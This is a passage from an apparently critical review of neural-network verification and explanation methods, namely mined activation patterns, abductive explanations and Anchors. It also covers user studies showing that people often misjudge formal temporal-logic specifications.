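Geng and colleagues also tried the method on a 2,568-neuron network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. No neuron behaved the same way for all the training images of a class, so no pattern with δ = 1.00 existed.

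They did not try to prove a rule for a whole class here. They took seven photographs that have a known adversarial example nearby, and asked whether the network always gives the right answer to inputs that are close to the photograph and also follow the class pattern. They checked only one wrong class per photograph. The table shows how many of the seven they could prove:

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
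|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The paper presents the last row as a tenfold increase in the radius, and therefore a region 10^3,072 times bigger, because a photograph has 3,072 input values. But that figure describes the whole neighbourhood, and the proof covers only the part that follows the pattern. The neighbourhood still contains adversarial examples that the network misclassifies, but they fall outside the rule because they don't follow the pattern. It would help to know how many ordinary photographs follow it, but Geng and colleagues do not report this for CIFAR-10.

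### Shorter patterns that cover more

The choice of δ is a crude way of deciding which neurons belong in a pattern. It keeps a neuron because the neuron behaves regularly, whether or not the proof depends on it. In 2024 Geng and colleagues loosened the δ = 0.99 patterns by dropping every neuron that the proof can do without, which made the rules shorter and raised their coverage:

| Digit | Neurons before | Neurons after | Test coverage before | Test coverage after |
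|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

For the digit 1, this coverage is about the same as that of the false pattern at δ = 1.00. The loosened pattern reaches it by selecting neurons for their use in the proof rather than for their regularity.

With one verifier call per neuron and a limit of five minutes per call, this could take up to 62 hours for the digit 1. When a call runs out of time, the method keeps the neuron, so some of the remaining neurons may be unnecessary. A faster version removes random groups of neurons and needs 25 to 33 calls. Its patterns are about 10% longer and cover 93% to 94% of the test images. Another version creates adversarial examples and keeps the neurons whose state in an example differs from the pattern, since those conditions may exclude the example. It calls the verifier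 only at the end. This took 15 to 21 calls, but the patterns kept 618 to 699 neurons and covered 81% to 86% of the test images.

The starting pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of the test images in this paper but 84% in the 2022 paper, although both use the same type of network and the same δ. The later paper does not explain the difference. The appendix also gives the digits 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 the same pattern sizes and nearly the same coverage as 0, 1 and 4, which looks like a copying error. Only the results in the table above are therefore reliable enough to use.

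It is also unclear what the verifier proved. The paper accepts a pattern as a specification if the rule holds for all inputs that follow the pattern, or only for those that are also near a reference image, and it does not state which of these the MNIST proofs establish. The first would give nearly all test images of these digits a guarantee, but the second would cover almost none, because the paper found no test image within 0.2 of a training image. An auditor would have to find out which was proved before relying on the 98%.

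Geng and colleagues also estimate that the regions grew by factors of a million to a billion. They measure a region by starting at a central training image, raising and lowering each pixel's value separately until the image no longer follows the pattern, and multiplying the resulting ranges. With 784 pixels, widening each range by 2.4% multiplies the product by 100 million. The number of test images that follow the pattern is a much better measure of how useful the shorter rule is.

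The loosened patterns are shorter but still hard to read. The one for the digit 1 fixes 491 neurons, almost half of the network. The most compact result comes from a 128-neuron network that classifies breast tumours, where the two patterns shrank from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32. They cover about 95% of the test cases. Even so, Geng and colleagues leave the meaning of individual neurons to future work.

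### Work since 2024

In the 2025 paper on Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues present two new MNIST rules that illustrate a choice every user of layer properties must make. The network's last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons.

The rule for the digit 5 concerns the layer of 10. It has a support of 4,332 and applies to 78% of the test images of a 5. Marabou proved it in only 15 seconds, for values within the range that occurred in the data. But this layer is at the end of a network with ten classes, so it must be the output layer, and its ten neurons are the scores of the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the other nine. Eight of these limits are below 2,202.6. For those eight digits, the rule amounts to "if 5 has a higher score, the answer is 5", which is true of any classifier. Only the limit for 9 is higher, at 2,664, so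 Marabou only had to prove that 9 cannot outscore 5. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues had warned that a rule too close to the output can cover everything and be uninteresting.

The rule for the digit 2 concerns the layer of 32 neurons, so it could reveal more about how the network works. It applies to only 18% of the test images of a 2, and about 5% of the test images that satisfy it are not correctly classified 2s. Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three.

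Other recent work uses activation patterns for different purposes. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) groups images whose patterns differ in few neurons, so that a verifier can check their neighbourhoods together. This saves time, but each proof still covers only a neighbourhood around each image. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) aims for more abstract and readable logic rules. It identifies finding ranges of values layer by layer and mapping them back to the input as a core difficulty of earlier methods. This step produced the unreadable pixel boxes.

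Some evidence suggests that classes in larger image classifiers have no common activation pattern. *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (2026) compares several networks on four collections of photographs, from CIFAR-10 to the much larger ImageNet. It finds that activation patterns vary widely within a class and often overlap between classes. This fits the 2022 CIFAR-10 results, where no neuron behaved the same way for a whole class. The paper proposes a different internal measure, called a decision pattern, which is much more consistent within each class.

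Geng and colleagues' attempt at VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, also suggests that the verifier's limits are only part of the problem with large networks. Even an unlimited verifier could prove only patterns that exist. The patterns they could not prove concern 8,192 neurons in the network's last layers. The shortest, for five classes, use 256 to 611 of these neurons and cover 44% to 87% of the test images. In a separate check, they altered images that followed a pattern until the network misclassified them, and none of the altered images still followed it. This is encouraging, but the patterns in this check covered only about 40% of a class's training images, so they also rejected most of the unaltered ones.

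### Is such a pattern a definition of the digit?

In 2022, Geng and colleagues wrote that the proved pattern for the digit 1 serves "to some extent" as a candidate "machine-checkable definition" of the digit. If this were right, an auditor could use the pattern to judge any digit classifier.

A definition of the digit 1 should include all 1s and nothing else. The 2022 pattern leaves out 176 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, while the loosened 2024 pattern leaves out only about 16, which is close to what a definition would need. But the patterns may also include images that aren't 1s. The proof shows that the network answers 1 for every input that follows the pattern, not that all these inputs look like a 1. The network has to give one of ten answers even for random static, and the pattern doesn't exclude images nobody would recognise as a digit. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming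 Language Challenge* (2025) notes that most attempts to specify correctness depend on the data manifold, meaning the distribution of inputs that the network will encounter. The inputs that follow a pattern aren't limited to that distribution. It would be easy to draw random images that follow the pattern and ask people what they see, but neither paper reports doing this.

The pattern also describes neurons rather than strokes. Someone told that a 1 is a single, roughly vertical line could sort images by eye. But to check whether an image follows the pattern, one has to run it through the network and record the neurons, and by then the network has already classified the image. The pattern therefore does not help anyone predict the network's behaviour, unlike the small wedge rule, which a person can check with two sums.

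A program can skip later computation by checking for a pattern in an early layer. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used mined patterns as shortcuts in a larger MNIST network, which stopped computing and gave its answer as soon as an image followed one of them. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. They tested the patterns on 5,000 images instead of proving them, and using them did not require anyone to read them.

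A further objection is that the definition is derived from the network it is supposed to test. People supplied the labels that decide which images count as 1s, so the pattern partly reflects human judgement. But its neurons belong to one network, so an auditor comparing two digit readers would have two unrelated definitions of the same digit. More importantly, the network cannot fail the test, because the researchers adjust or discard any pattern for which the verifier finds a counterexample. The aircraft network, by contrast, could have broken the requirement to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and to the left or behind, because engineers wrote that rule without looking at the neurons.

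Geng and colleagues present a test image labeled 7 as following their proved pattern for the digit 1. This conflicts with their own count, in which no image of another digit follows the proved pattern and eight follow the unproved one at δ = 1.00. The image may be one of those eight. Either way, patterns and labels sometimes disagree, since 24 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label at δ = 0.99.

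The authors blame the labels and print a selection of such images in an appendix. But they chose the examples themselves, and they don't report asking anyone who had not seen the network's answer to judge the images. They also suggest that, without these noisy images, all images of a digit follow the same pattern. But the 176 missing 1s they report are far too many to be labelling errors.

If every disagreement counts as evidence against the label, the pattern can never be wrong, so it no longer tests the network. The 24 images could still give an auditor a short list for people to examine without seeing the label or the network's answer. If most people read an image as a 1, the auditor has found an error in the data. If they read it as a 7, the auditor has found a mistake that the network makes while following its usual pattern for a 1. For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, the proof guarantees that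 the network will make the same mistake on every input in that region that people would read as a 7.

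## Provable explanations of single decisions and their size

A class pattern for a digit lists hundreds of neurons that nobody can relate to anything visible in the image. Other researchers explain single decisions in terms of the inputs. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the remaining features take. It is a mined property whose precondition is that these features have these values. The features are pixels or measurements, so a person can at least look at them, though how much that helps probably depends on how many there are.

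### Which values are enough

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their work with a network that has three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

It predicts class 1 when a is at least 4b, and class 2 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 3), a is 5 and b is 0, so it predicts class 1.

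We can explain this decision by starting with all three values fixed, freeing one feature at a time, and having a verifier check whether the prediction can change. With x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3, neuron b stays off for every x₁, so x₁ can remain free. Freeing x₂ as well allows the input (0, 4, 3), where a is 3 and b is 1, which gives class 2, so x₂ has to stay fixed. Freeing x₃ instead allows (0, 1, 0), which also gives class 2. The explanation is therefore "if x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3, class 1".

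As with activation patterns, the result depends on the order, and other orders keep x₁ and x₃ or x₁ and x₂ instead. Each of these explanations covers only a line through the cube of possible inputs.

### Explanations made of hundreds of pixels

In 2023 Min Wu and two colleagues applied this procedure to image classifiers in the tool VeriX, which uses the verifier Marabou. Freeing one pixel at a time takes 784 verifier calls for a digit image, so their later version, VeriX+, tests groups of pixels together.

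Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, first shrink the network to 10% of its neurons. They merge neurons that behave alike and replace exact outputs with intervals that certainly contain them. If the right class keeps the highest score in the small network, it also keeps it in the original. If the intervals overlap, so the answer is unclear, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again, up to the full network if necessary.

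*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that frees many pixels in one step. It uses a verifier's approximate bounds to calculate a margin for each rival class, which is how far the class is guaranteed to trail on the original image, and each pixel's contribution to each rival, which is how much the pixel could help that rival if it were free. A set of pixels can be freed together if, for every rival, their contributions add up to no more than the margin. In the paper's example, the margins are 10 and 20, and three features contribute 2, 7 and 3 to the first rival and 8, 4 and 3 to the second. Together they contribute 12 to the first rival, which exceeds its margin of 10, so one of them has to stay in the explanation.

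The table compares both methods with older ones. The radius here limits only the free pixels.

| Images and network | Pixels in the image | Radius | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 10 neurons | 784 | 0.05 | VeriX+: 280 kept, 14 s | FAME: 225 kept, 9 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | 784 | 0.05 | VeriX+: 160 kept, 57 s | FAME: 122 kept, 6 s |
| Traffic signs, 2 layers of 10 neurons | 1,024 | 0.01 | VeriX+: 313 kept, 56 s | FAME: 333 kept, 5 s |
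| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 1,024 | 0.01 | VeriX+: 338 kept, 185 s | FAME: 322 kept, 7 s |
| Digits, 7 layers of 200 neurons | 784 | 0.01 | One by one: 409 kept after 100 s | Merging: 204 kept after 100 s |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional | 1,024 | 0.001 | One by one: 449 kept after 1,000 s | Merging: 308 kept after 1,000 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 0.01 | One by one: 502 kept after 10,000 s | Merging: 231 kept after 10,000 s |

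The gains are mostly in speed. Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations than VeriX+, but its explanations are larger on one of their four networks. When the merging method and the method it is compared with both run to completion, they produce the same explanation, and merging takes roughly half to two thirds of the time. Merging seems to halve the explanations for digits and traffic signs only because the researchers stopped both methods at a time limit.

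FAME also handled a deeper network for photographs, with two residual blocks, on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. Its main search took about 32 minutes per image on a server's graphics processor and freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average, leaving more than half the image in the explanation. The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure. The additional steps can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images.

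All these numbers are far above the seven to nine items that people can supposedly keep in mind at once. The comparison is a little unfair to images, because people don't read pixels one by one, and 122 pixels could form a single recognisable stroke. But they could also be scattered dots. Neither paper reports showing its explanations to anyone who had to use them. Both assume, as is common in this field, that smaller explanations are better.

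The explanations also cover very little, since one that keeps 204 pixels applies only to a single image and variations of it too small to see. Image files normally store 256 levels of brightness, so neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. With a radius of 0.001, as in the experiment on photographs, no stored image except the original meets the precondition. A radius of 0.01 allows a change of up to two levels. The largest radius in the table is 0.05, and Geng and colleagues found no test digit within even 0.2 of a training image with the same label.

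A larger radius would cover more but make the explanations longer. In FAME, a free pixel uses more of the budget the further its value may change, and the budget does not grow, so fewer pixels can be free. The approximate bounds also become looser. Kolárik and colleagues ran VeriX with no limit on how far a free pixel's value could change. In the three digits they display, only a few isolated pixels could change, so the explanations must have kept almost the whole image.

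### A wide region and a formula of a hundred megabytes

A list of fixed values covers so little partly because it cannot express relations between inputs. In the small network, neuron b is off whenever x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. When b is off, a is at least 4b, so the network predicts class 1. The rule "if x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, class 1" therefore covers five sixths of the cube. That is nearly all of the class 1 region, which occupies about 91% of the cube, whereas the abductive explanation covers only a line.

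Kolárik and colleagues look for formulas of this kind in larger networks. They give a general-purpose logic solver a description of the network, the pixel values of one image, and the claim that the network chooses a different class. The solver proves that these three statements cannot all be true. The explanation is a weaker statement about the pixels alone, which a technique called Craig interpolation extracts from the proof. It is true of the image and still rules out every other class. The method needs one proof instead of one per pixel.

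An earlier version of this method never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new version simplifies the proof by fixing neurons in the state they have for the image, and it adds those states to the explanation as conditions so that the result stays sound. In the small network, fixing a on and b off produces the inequality above, along with the condition 2x₁ + x₃ > 0, which fails only if x₁ and x₃ are both zero. This is the same kind of region as the input properties that Gopinath and colleagues mined. The method can also leave some neurons unfixed and only tell the solver which state to try first. In tests on networks of up to 14 layers with 50 neurons each, some settings timed out on the deeper networks, but the method still went well beyond the earlier version's limit.

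On networks that predict the risk of a heart attack, fixing neurons made the region larger, even though the added conditions would be expected to make it smaller. In every comparison, the explanation with all neurons fixed contained the one with none fixed. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the simpler constraints make it easier for interpolation to generalise.

Pictures are the only evidence that the regions are wider than VeriX's. They show two-dimensional slices of the input space for a heart-attack network with one hidden layer, and how far the pixels in images of three digits could darken. The pictures look convincing, but nobody has measured what share of realistic inputs the formulas cover. With the fastest interpolation setting, the formula usually covered only the explained input, so having a formula doesn't guarantee a wide region.

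The new method's formulas are also very large, at up to tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for an explanation from VeriX. Some of this size comes from fixing every neuron in 14 layers of 50, which gives 700 inequalities. Each can involve all 784 pixels, which makes about 550,000 coefficients before the solver's additions. The largest formulas are as long as a few hundred novels, at roughly half a megabyte of text per novel.

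Nobody could read such a formula. Kolárik and colleagues reply that its size does not hinder interpretation, because other programs can turn it into a picture within seconds. Their digit pictures, for example, show an altered image that the formula still covers. But that image is only one point in the region, so it illustrates the rule without showing a person which other images the guarantee includes. A program could use the formula to check whether a new image falls inside the region, much as the aircraft patterns helped a verifier without anyone reading them.

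### Short rules that a verifier refutes

Anchors, a widely used method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues published in 2018, tests its explanations by sampling instead of proving them. It fixes a few features, fills in the others at random, and accepts the fixed features as an explanation if the prediction stays the same often enough, by default in 95% of cases. It is fast and needs no access to the weights.

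Bassan and colleagues used their verifier to check rules from Anchors for 100 images per dataset. Only 25% of the rules for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for photographs were sufficient. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the merging method took between two minutes and almost three hours.

Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, also tested Anchors, on networks that predict the next step in a business process such as a loan application or a help-desk ticket. Anchors found sufficient rules for between 2% and 16% of the predictions in four company logs. These figures are low partly because they count every prediction for which Anchors ran longer than ten minutes as a failure. In one log, Anchors finished for only 4% of predictions, and about half of those rules passed. The researchers checked the rules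 on random samples instead of proving them, so some rules that passed may not be sufficient.

An Anchors rule that fails a verifier's test can still be useful, since Anchors only aims to be right 95% of the time. For decision trees, a program can check exactly whether a rule meets that target by counting how many of the inputs it covers get the same prediction. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* for trees trained on seven datasets, treating all combinations of input values as equally likely and giving Anchors samples drawn in the same way. The average share of covered inputs with the same prediction ranged from 32% to 97% across the datasets, and reached 95% on only one. On six of the seven, the Anchors rules were also longer than the exact explanations, for instance 28 features instead of 7 for a spam filter.

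### Why short, sound and wide are hard to combine

A sound rule must hold for every combination of values of the features it leaves out. If each of 784 pixels has a little influence, 700 free pixels can together change the prediction. A rule can prevent this by restricting each pixel to tiny changes, but then it covers almost nothing. Otherwise, it has to keep most of the pixels or use a formula to describe how they may vary together. A rule that does none of these will usually have a counterexample, as most of the Anchors rules for images do.

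Explanations tend to be long for networks that spread a decision over many inputs. The exact explanations of the decision trees had only four to eight features on average, because such a tree tests only a few features for each decision. A network that relied on a few inputs would have short explanations too.

### Giving up certainty

Marques-Silva (2024), one of the field's founders, concedes in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability* that abductive explanations can be much larger than a person can understand. One remedy the survey describes is the probabilistic explanation, which only has to guarantee the prediction for a large enough share of the inputs it covers.

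*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example of a decision tree whose three features have four, five and four possible values, which makes 80 possible inputs. For the input (2, 3, 1), all three values are needed to guarantee the tree's classification. If a 70% probability is enough, x₃ = 1 suffices, since 14 of the 20 inputs with that value get the same class. But the tree puts 44 of all 80 inputs in that class, so knowing that x₃ = 1 only raises the probability of the class from 55% to 70%.

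The reduction in size varies a lot. In the 2022 decision-tree experiments, explanations for the spam filter shrank from 7.4 features to 3.7 at a 95% threshold and to 2.4 at 90%. For a tree that recognises letters, they shrank only from 8.2 to 7.7. On binarized neural networks, whose weights and hidden neurons take only the values 1 and −1, explanations became one to two thirds shorter. A two-thirds cut would still leave 75 of the 225 pixels that FAME kept for a digit.

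The percentage also depends on which inputs one counts. These papers treat every combination of values as equally likely, and almost every combination of pixel values looks like random static. A rule that holds for 95% of such images could fail for most real images or hold for all of them. An auditor may also care most about the remaining 5%, where the rule offers no guidance.

### Ranges instead of values

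Inflated explanations keep the certainty but replace each fixed value with a set or range of values. In the small network, "x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3" can become "x₂ is at most 2 and x₃ is at least 2". With these ranges, x₂ never exceeds x₃, so b stays off and the rule is still sound. The new rule is as short as the old one but covers a quarter of the cube instead of a line. It still covers much less than the inequality, because a box cannot express a relation between two inputs.

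Marques-Silva's example has 12 possible inputs. The plain explanation fixes two features and covers two inputs, and allowing one of those features a second value raises the coverage to four. The survey wrongly gives the output of both rules as 1/2 instead of 0, although the surrounding text is right. As with the impossible aircraft rule, the printed rule alone would mislead a reader.

Ranges suit inputs that have names, like those in the aircraft rules that experts approved. For images, ranges widen the region the explanation covers but leave the number of pixels unchanged, so the result is hardly more readable than the pixel boxes for digits.

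### Leaving out impossible inputs

An abductive explanation may be longer than necessary because, in its original form, it has to hold for every combination of input values, including those that never occur. Suppose x₂ measures part of the total x₁ + x₃ and so can never exceed it. The small network would then predict class 1 for every real input, and the explanation would be empty. The two values it does contain would serve only to exclude impossible inputs.

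In the business logs, each event has a number that gives its place in the sequence, so a log in which event 4 comes before event 3 is invalid. One rule from Anchors fixed a single event number, as if the others could change freely. Bassan and colleagues instead treat all event numbers as given.

Marques-Silva's survey reports a general version of this reply, in which a program infers constraints on the inputs and the explanation only has to hold for inputs that satisfy them. This can shorten the explanation but never lengthen it, since the explanation has fewer inputs to cover. But the guarantee now depends on the constraints. Constraints learned from past data may exclude an unusual input that later occurs, and an attacker can send inputs that would never occur naturally. For images, the usual substitute for such constraints is a radius around one image, which also excludes nearly all realistic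 images.

### Training a network to give short reasons

Bassan, Gur and their colleagues changed the network instead of the explanation method. During training, their network predicts the next step in a business process and marks the input values that supposedly suffice for the prediction. The training procedure then replaces the unmarked values with random ones and runs the network again. It penalises the network for changing its prediction and for marking many values.

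Between 41% and 81% of the resulting explanations were sufficient, depending on the log and the training settings, compared with at most 16% for Anchors on an ordinary network. The network produces its explanations in milliseconds. In the better of the two training settings, accuracy rose on two logs and fell on the other two, by at most four percentage points. But the researchers checked sufficiency only by sampling, so none of these explanations has been proven sufficient.

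Here too, shorter explanations were less often sufficient. On the help-desk log, explanations averaged 16 values, but this count apparently includes the position numbers of all 15 event slots, which the method always fixes, so the network itself selected only about one value. Of these explanations, 41% were sufficient. With a weaker penalty on length, the network selected about eight values, and 74% of the explanations were sufficient.

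This remedy is also of little use to an outside auditor, because the developer has to build it in during training.

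## Experiments in which people checked formal specifications

Apart from the aircraft rules that experts confirmed, hardly any of the rules described so far had readers outside the team that produced them. Robotics researchers have tested how well people understand another kind of formal rule, which limits how a robot may move. These rules come from an engineer or a learning program rather than from a network's neurons, but like mined properties, they have an exact meaning and cover many cases at once. Researchers often call them easy to interpret for that reason. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about rules in temporal logic, a family of languages for describing behaviour over time. Only three cited research on people to support the claim, and none had anyone but its own authors interpret a rule.

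### A rule that reads well and permits a failure

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position. Its two main operators are G ("globally") and F ("finally"), and each has a time window. G[0,20](d > 1) means that d is greater than 1 at every step from 0 to 20. F[0,20](d > 1) means that d is greater than 1 at at least one of those steps.

Take a made-up rule for a robot that has to fetch a flag and bring it home within 20 steps, without ever coming within one square of an opponent (∧ means "and"):

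G[0,20](distance to opponent > 1) ∧ F[0,20](at the flag) ∧ F[0,20](at home)

The first part keeps the robot away from the opponent, the second sends it to the flag and the third sends it home. A robot that starts at home can obey this rule and still fail the task. It satisfies the third part at step 0, before it has moved, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. The rule still looks right because each part requires something the robot has to do.

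A correct rule would replace the last two parts with F[0,10](at the flag ∧ F[0,10](at home)), where the second time window starts only once the robot is at the flag. Someone may translate every symbol in the first version correctly and still miss the fault. In ordinary English, "it goes to the flag and it goes home" implies an order, so a reader who puts the formula into words still adds that order without noticing that the formula lacks it.

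### Does a robot that obeys the rule always win?

Siu and colleagues gave this kind of task to 62 adults from the general public and formal-methods research groups. Each question showed a rule for the blue team and a map of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, in which the opponents never moved. Participants chose between three answers: blue always wins if it obeys the rule, no plan can obey the rule, or some plan obeys the rule and loses. The second answer describes vacuous rules, which an auditor of mined properties would also need to spot. Participants practised with feedback, then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60, and earned more for each correct answer.

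The researchers presented the rules as formulas, indented English text, and decision trees. Participants liked the text best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither did the length of a rule or how deeply its parts were nested, although all the rules were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. Approving every rule without reading it would give about 50%, because half of the 60 cases were rules that did guarantee a win.

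People who knew formal methods did better, but only weakly so (rank correlation 0.28), and the scores of the 13 most familiar participants varied widely. Those 13 were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An audit team would therefore have gained little by trusting its most confident member.

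### The bias towards approving

Participants were usually right when a rule guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In the flag example, they would find one, because a plan that fetches the flag and returns obeys the faulty rule. Finding the fault requires looking for a plan that obeys the rule and loses.

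Programmers show the same bias. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a postcondition written by a language model, and asked whether the postcondition was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience made no detectable difference.

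The gap was largest for a function that returns, in sorted order, the distinct values that two lists share. The faulty postcondition compares the output with a sorted list of the values in the first list that also occur in the second. If the first list contains 1 twice and the second list also contains 1, the comparison list contains 1 twice, so the postcondition rejects the correct output. Only 10% of the participants who saw this version recognised it as wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

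Suppose an auditor has 100 rules, 10 of them bad, and reviewers who perform like these programmers. The reviewers would approve about 67 of the 90 good rules and 5 of the 10 bad ones, so the share of bad rules would fall only from 10% to about 7%. About 23 of the 28 rules they rejected would be good.

Plain-language comments beside the postconditions did not improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate with comments that left out part of a postcondition than with exact comments, and more confident than with no comment. This matters for mined rules because a readable summary of a long rule nearly always leaves something out.

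Language models might take over some of the checking, but they also tend to accept bad specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex judged program specifications it had written. It accepted 49 of the 191 that failed a test and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. It did better than the programmers, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

### Making people show their work

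In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, a teaching method in which students work on examples instead of only reading. The 55 participants, again mostly from the general public, judged ten rules for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

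A control group judged whether each rule was valid. The other two groups also had to draw paths on the map. They could call a rule valid only after drawing three winning paths that obeyed it, and invalid only after drawing one losing path that obeyed it. In one of these two groups, a program checked each path against the rule and rejected any that broke it.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
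| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, although drawing paths took almost twice as long. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. These figures exclude eight people who, judging by their speed or careless answers, had given up. The 65% is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 45%, because people chose between two answers in this study and among three in the earlier one, so guesses were more likely to be right here.

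Hurley and colleagues did not find the approval bias. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. In two of the groups, approving a rule took more work than rejecting it, which may have offset the bias, or the study may have been too small to detect it. The bias is well supported but doesn't appear in every setting.

The paths also show that understanding a rule and judging it are different skills. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule. When a rule was bad, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. Some people who followed the rule correctly found three winning paths and missed the losing one. Others gave the right verdict but supported it with a path that the rule forbids, which in an audit would give the developer a false counterexample. A program can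 easily catch paths that break the rule, and the one used in the feedback group rejected 108 of 506.

One participant described a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." A verifier also searches for failures in this way. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

### What readers believe the symbols mean

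Some errors come from the specification language itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL without numerical time windows. They began the project after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and an audience with some knowledge of the logic did not notice.

They asked students in an advanced logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, to translate formulas into English and English into formulas:

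| Group | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

A program writes mined rules, so auditors only have to read them, which is the easier task. The researchers still misread about one formula in seven.

Two misreadings were especially common. The first was of "red until green", which in LTL requires green to come on eventually. About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 later ones missed this at least once and treated the formula as true if red stays on forever. The second was of formulas without G, which describe only the first moment. For example, "if red is on, it is on again three steps later" applies only at the start, but many readers took it to hold at every moment and so believed it guaranteed much more than it does.

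Specialists make these mistakes too. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) reports a later survey of people at a research symposium, which tested them on a version of LTL for sequences that end. They described 20% of the formulas wrongly and wrote 34% wrongly. Users of an online LTL tutor also made mistakes, according to *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). Roughly 254 users got 23% of 2,261 questions wrong, most often because they assumed an "always" that was not in the formula.

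### Judging examples instead of formulas

The most promising recent remedy is to have people judge examples instead of reading the formula. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool for people who ask a language model to write a formal rule. PICK takes several candidate rules, finds examples on which they disagree, and asks the person whether each example should be allowed. Each answer counts for or against every candidate, and PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it.

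One experiment tested the tool on regular expressions, which are patterns that define acceptable strings of text. Fifty people chose from a list of four candidates, and two groups of 50 used the tool, one with the list visible and one without it.

| Task | Chose from the list | Tool with list | Tool without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
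| Dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The date task is the closest to an audit, because the right answer was to reject every candidate. Only about a quarter of the people who read the candidates did so, compared with about two thirds of those who judged examples. It is much easier to see that 99/99/2020 is not a date than to see that a formal specification accepts it. The tool also improved accuracy on rules about who may access which data and helped novices match trained people on linear temporal logic (LTL), but it brought no significant gain on variable names.

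Examples do not always help. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (*In the Heart of the Beholder*, 2026) gave 63 students small sets of logical statements and asked which conclusions followed. Students who saw counterexamples scored 21.5 out of 24, and those who saw no explanation scored 21.2. The tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. In an earlier series of crowdsourced studies, Danas (2016) found that the smallest possible counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

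Liking an explanation is also a poor sign that it helps people. In interviews that Borgwardt and colleagues describe, most of the 18 participants preferred explanations to none, although the experiment with students had found no benefit. This is a reason to give less weight to studies that only collect ratings, such as *SpecSyn* (2026), where 17 students rated machine-written specifications about as helpful as reference ones.

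### How far this carries over to mined properties

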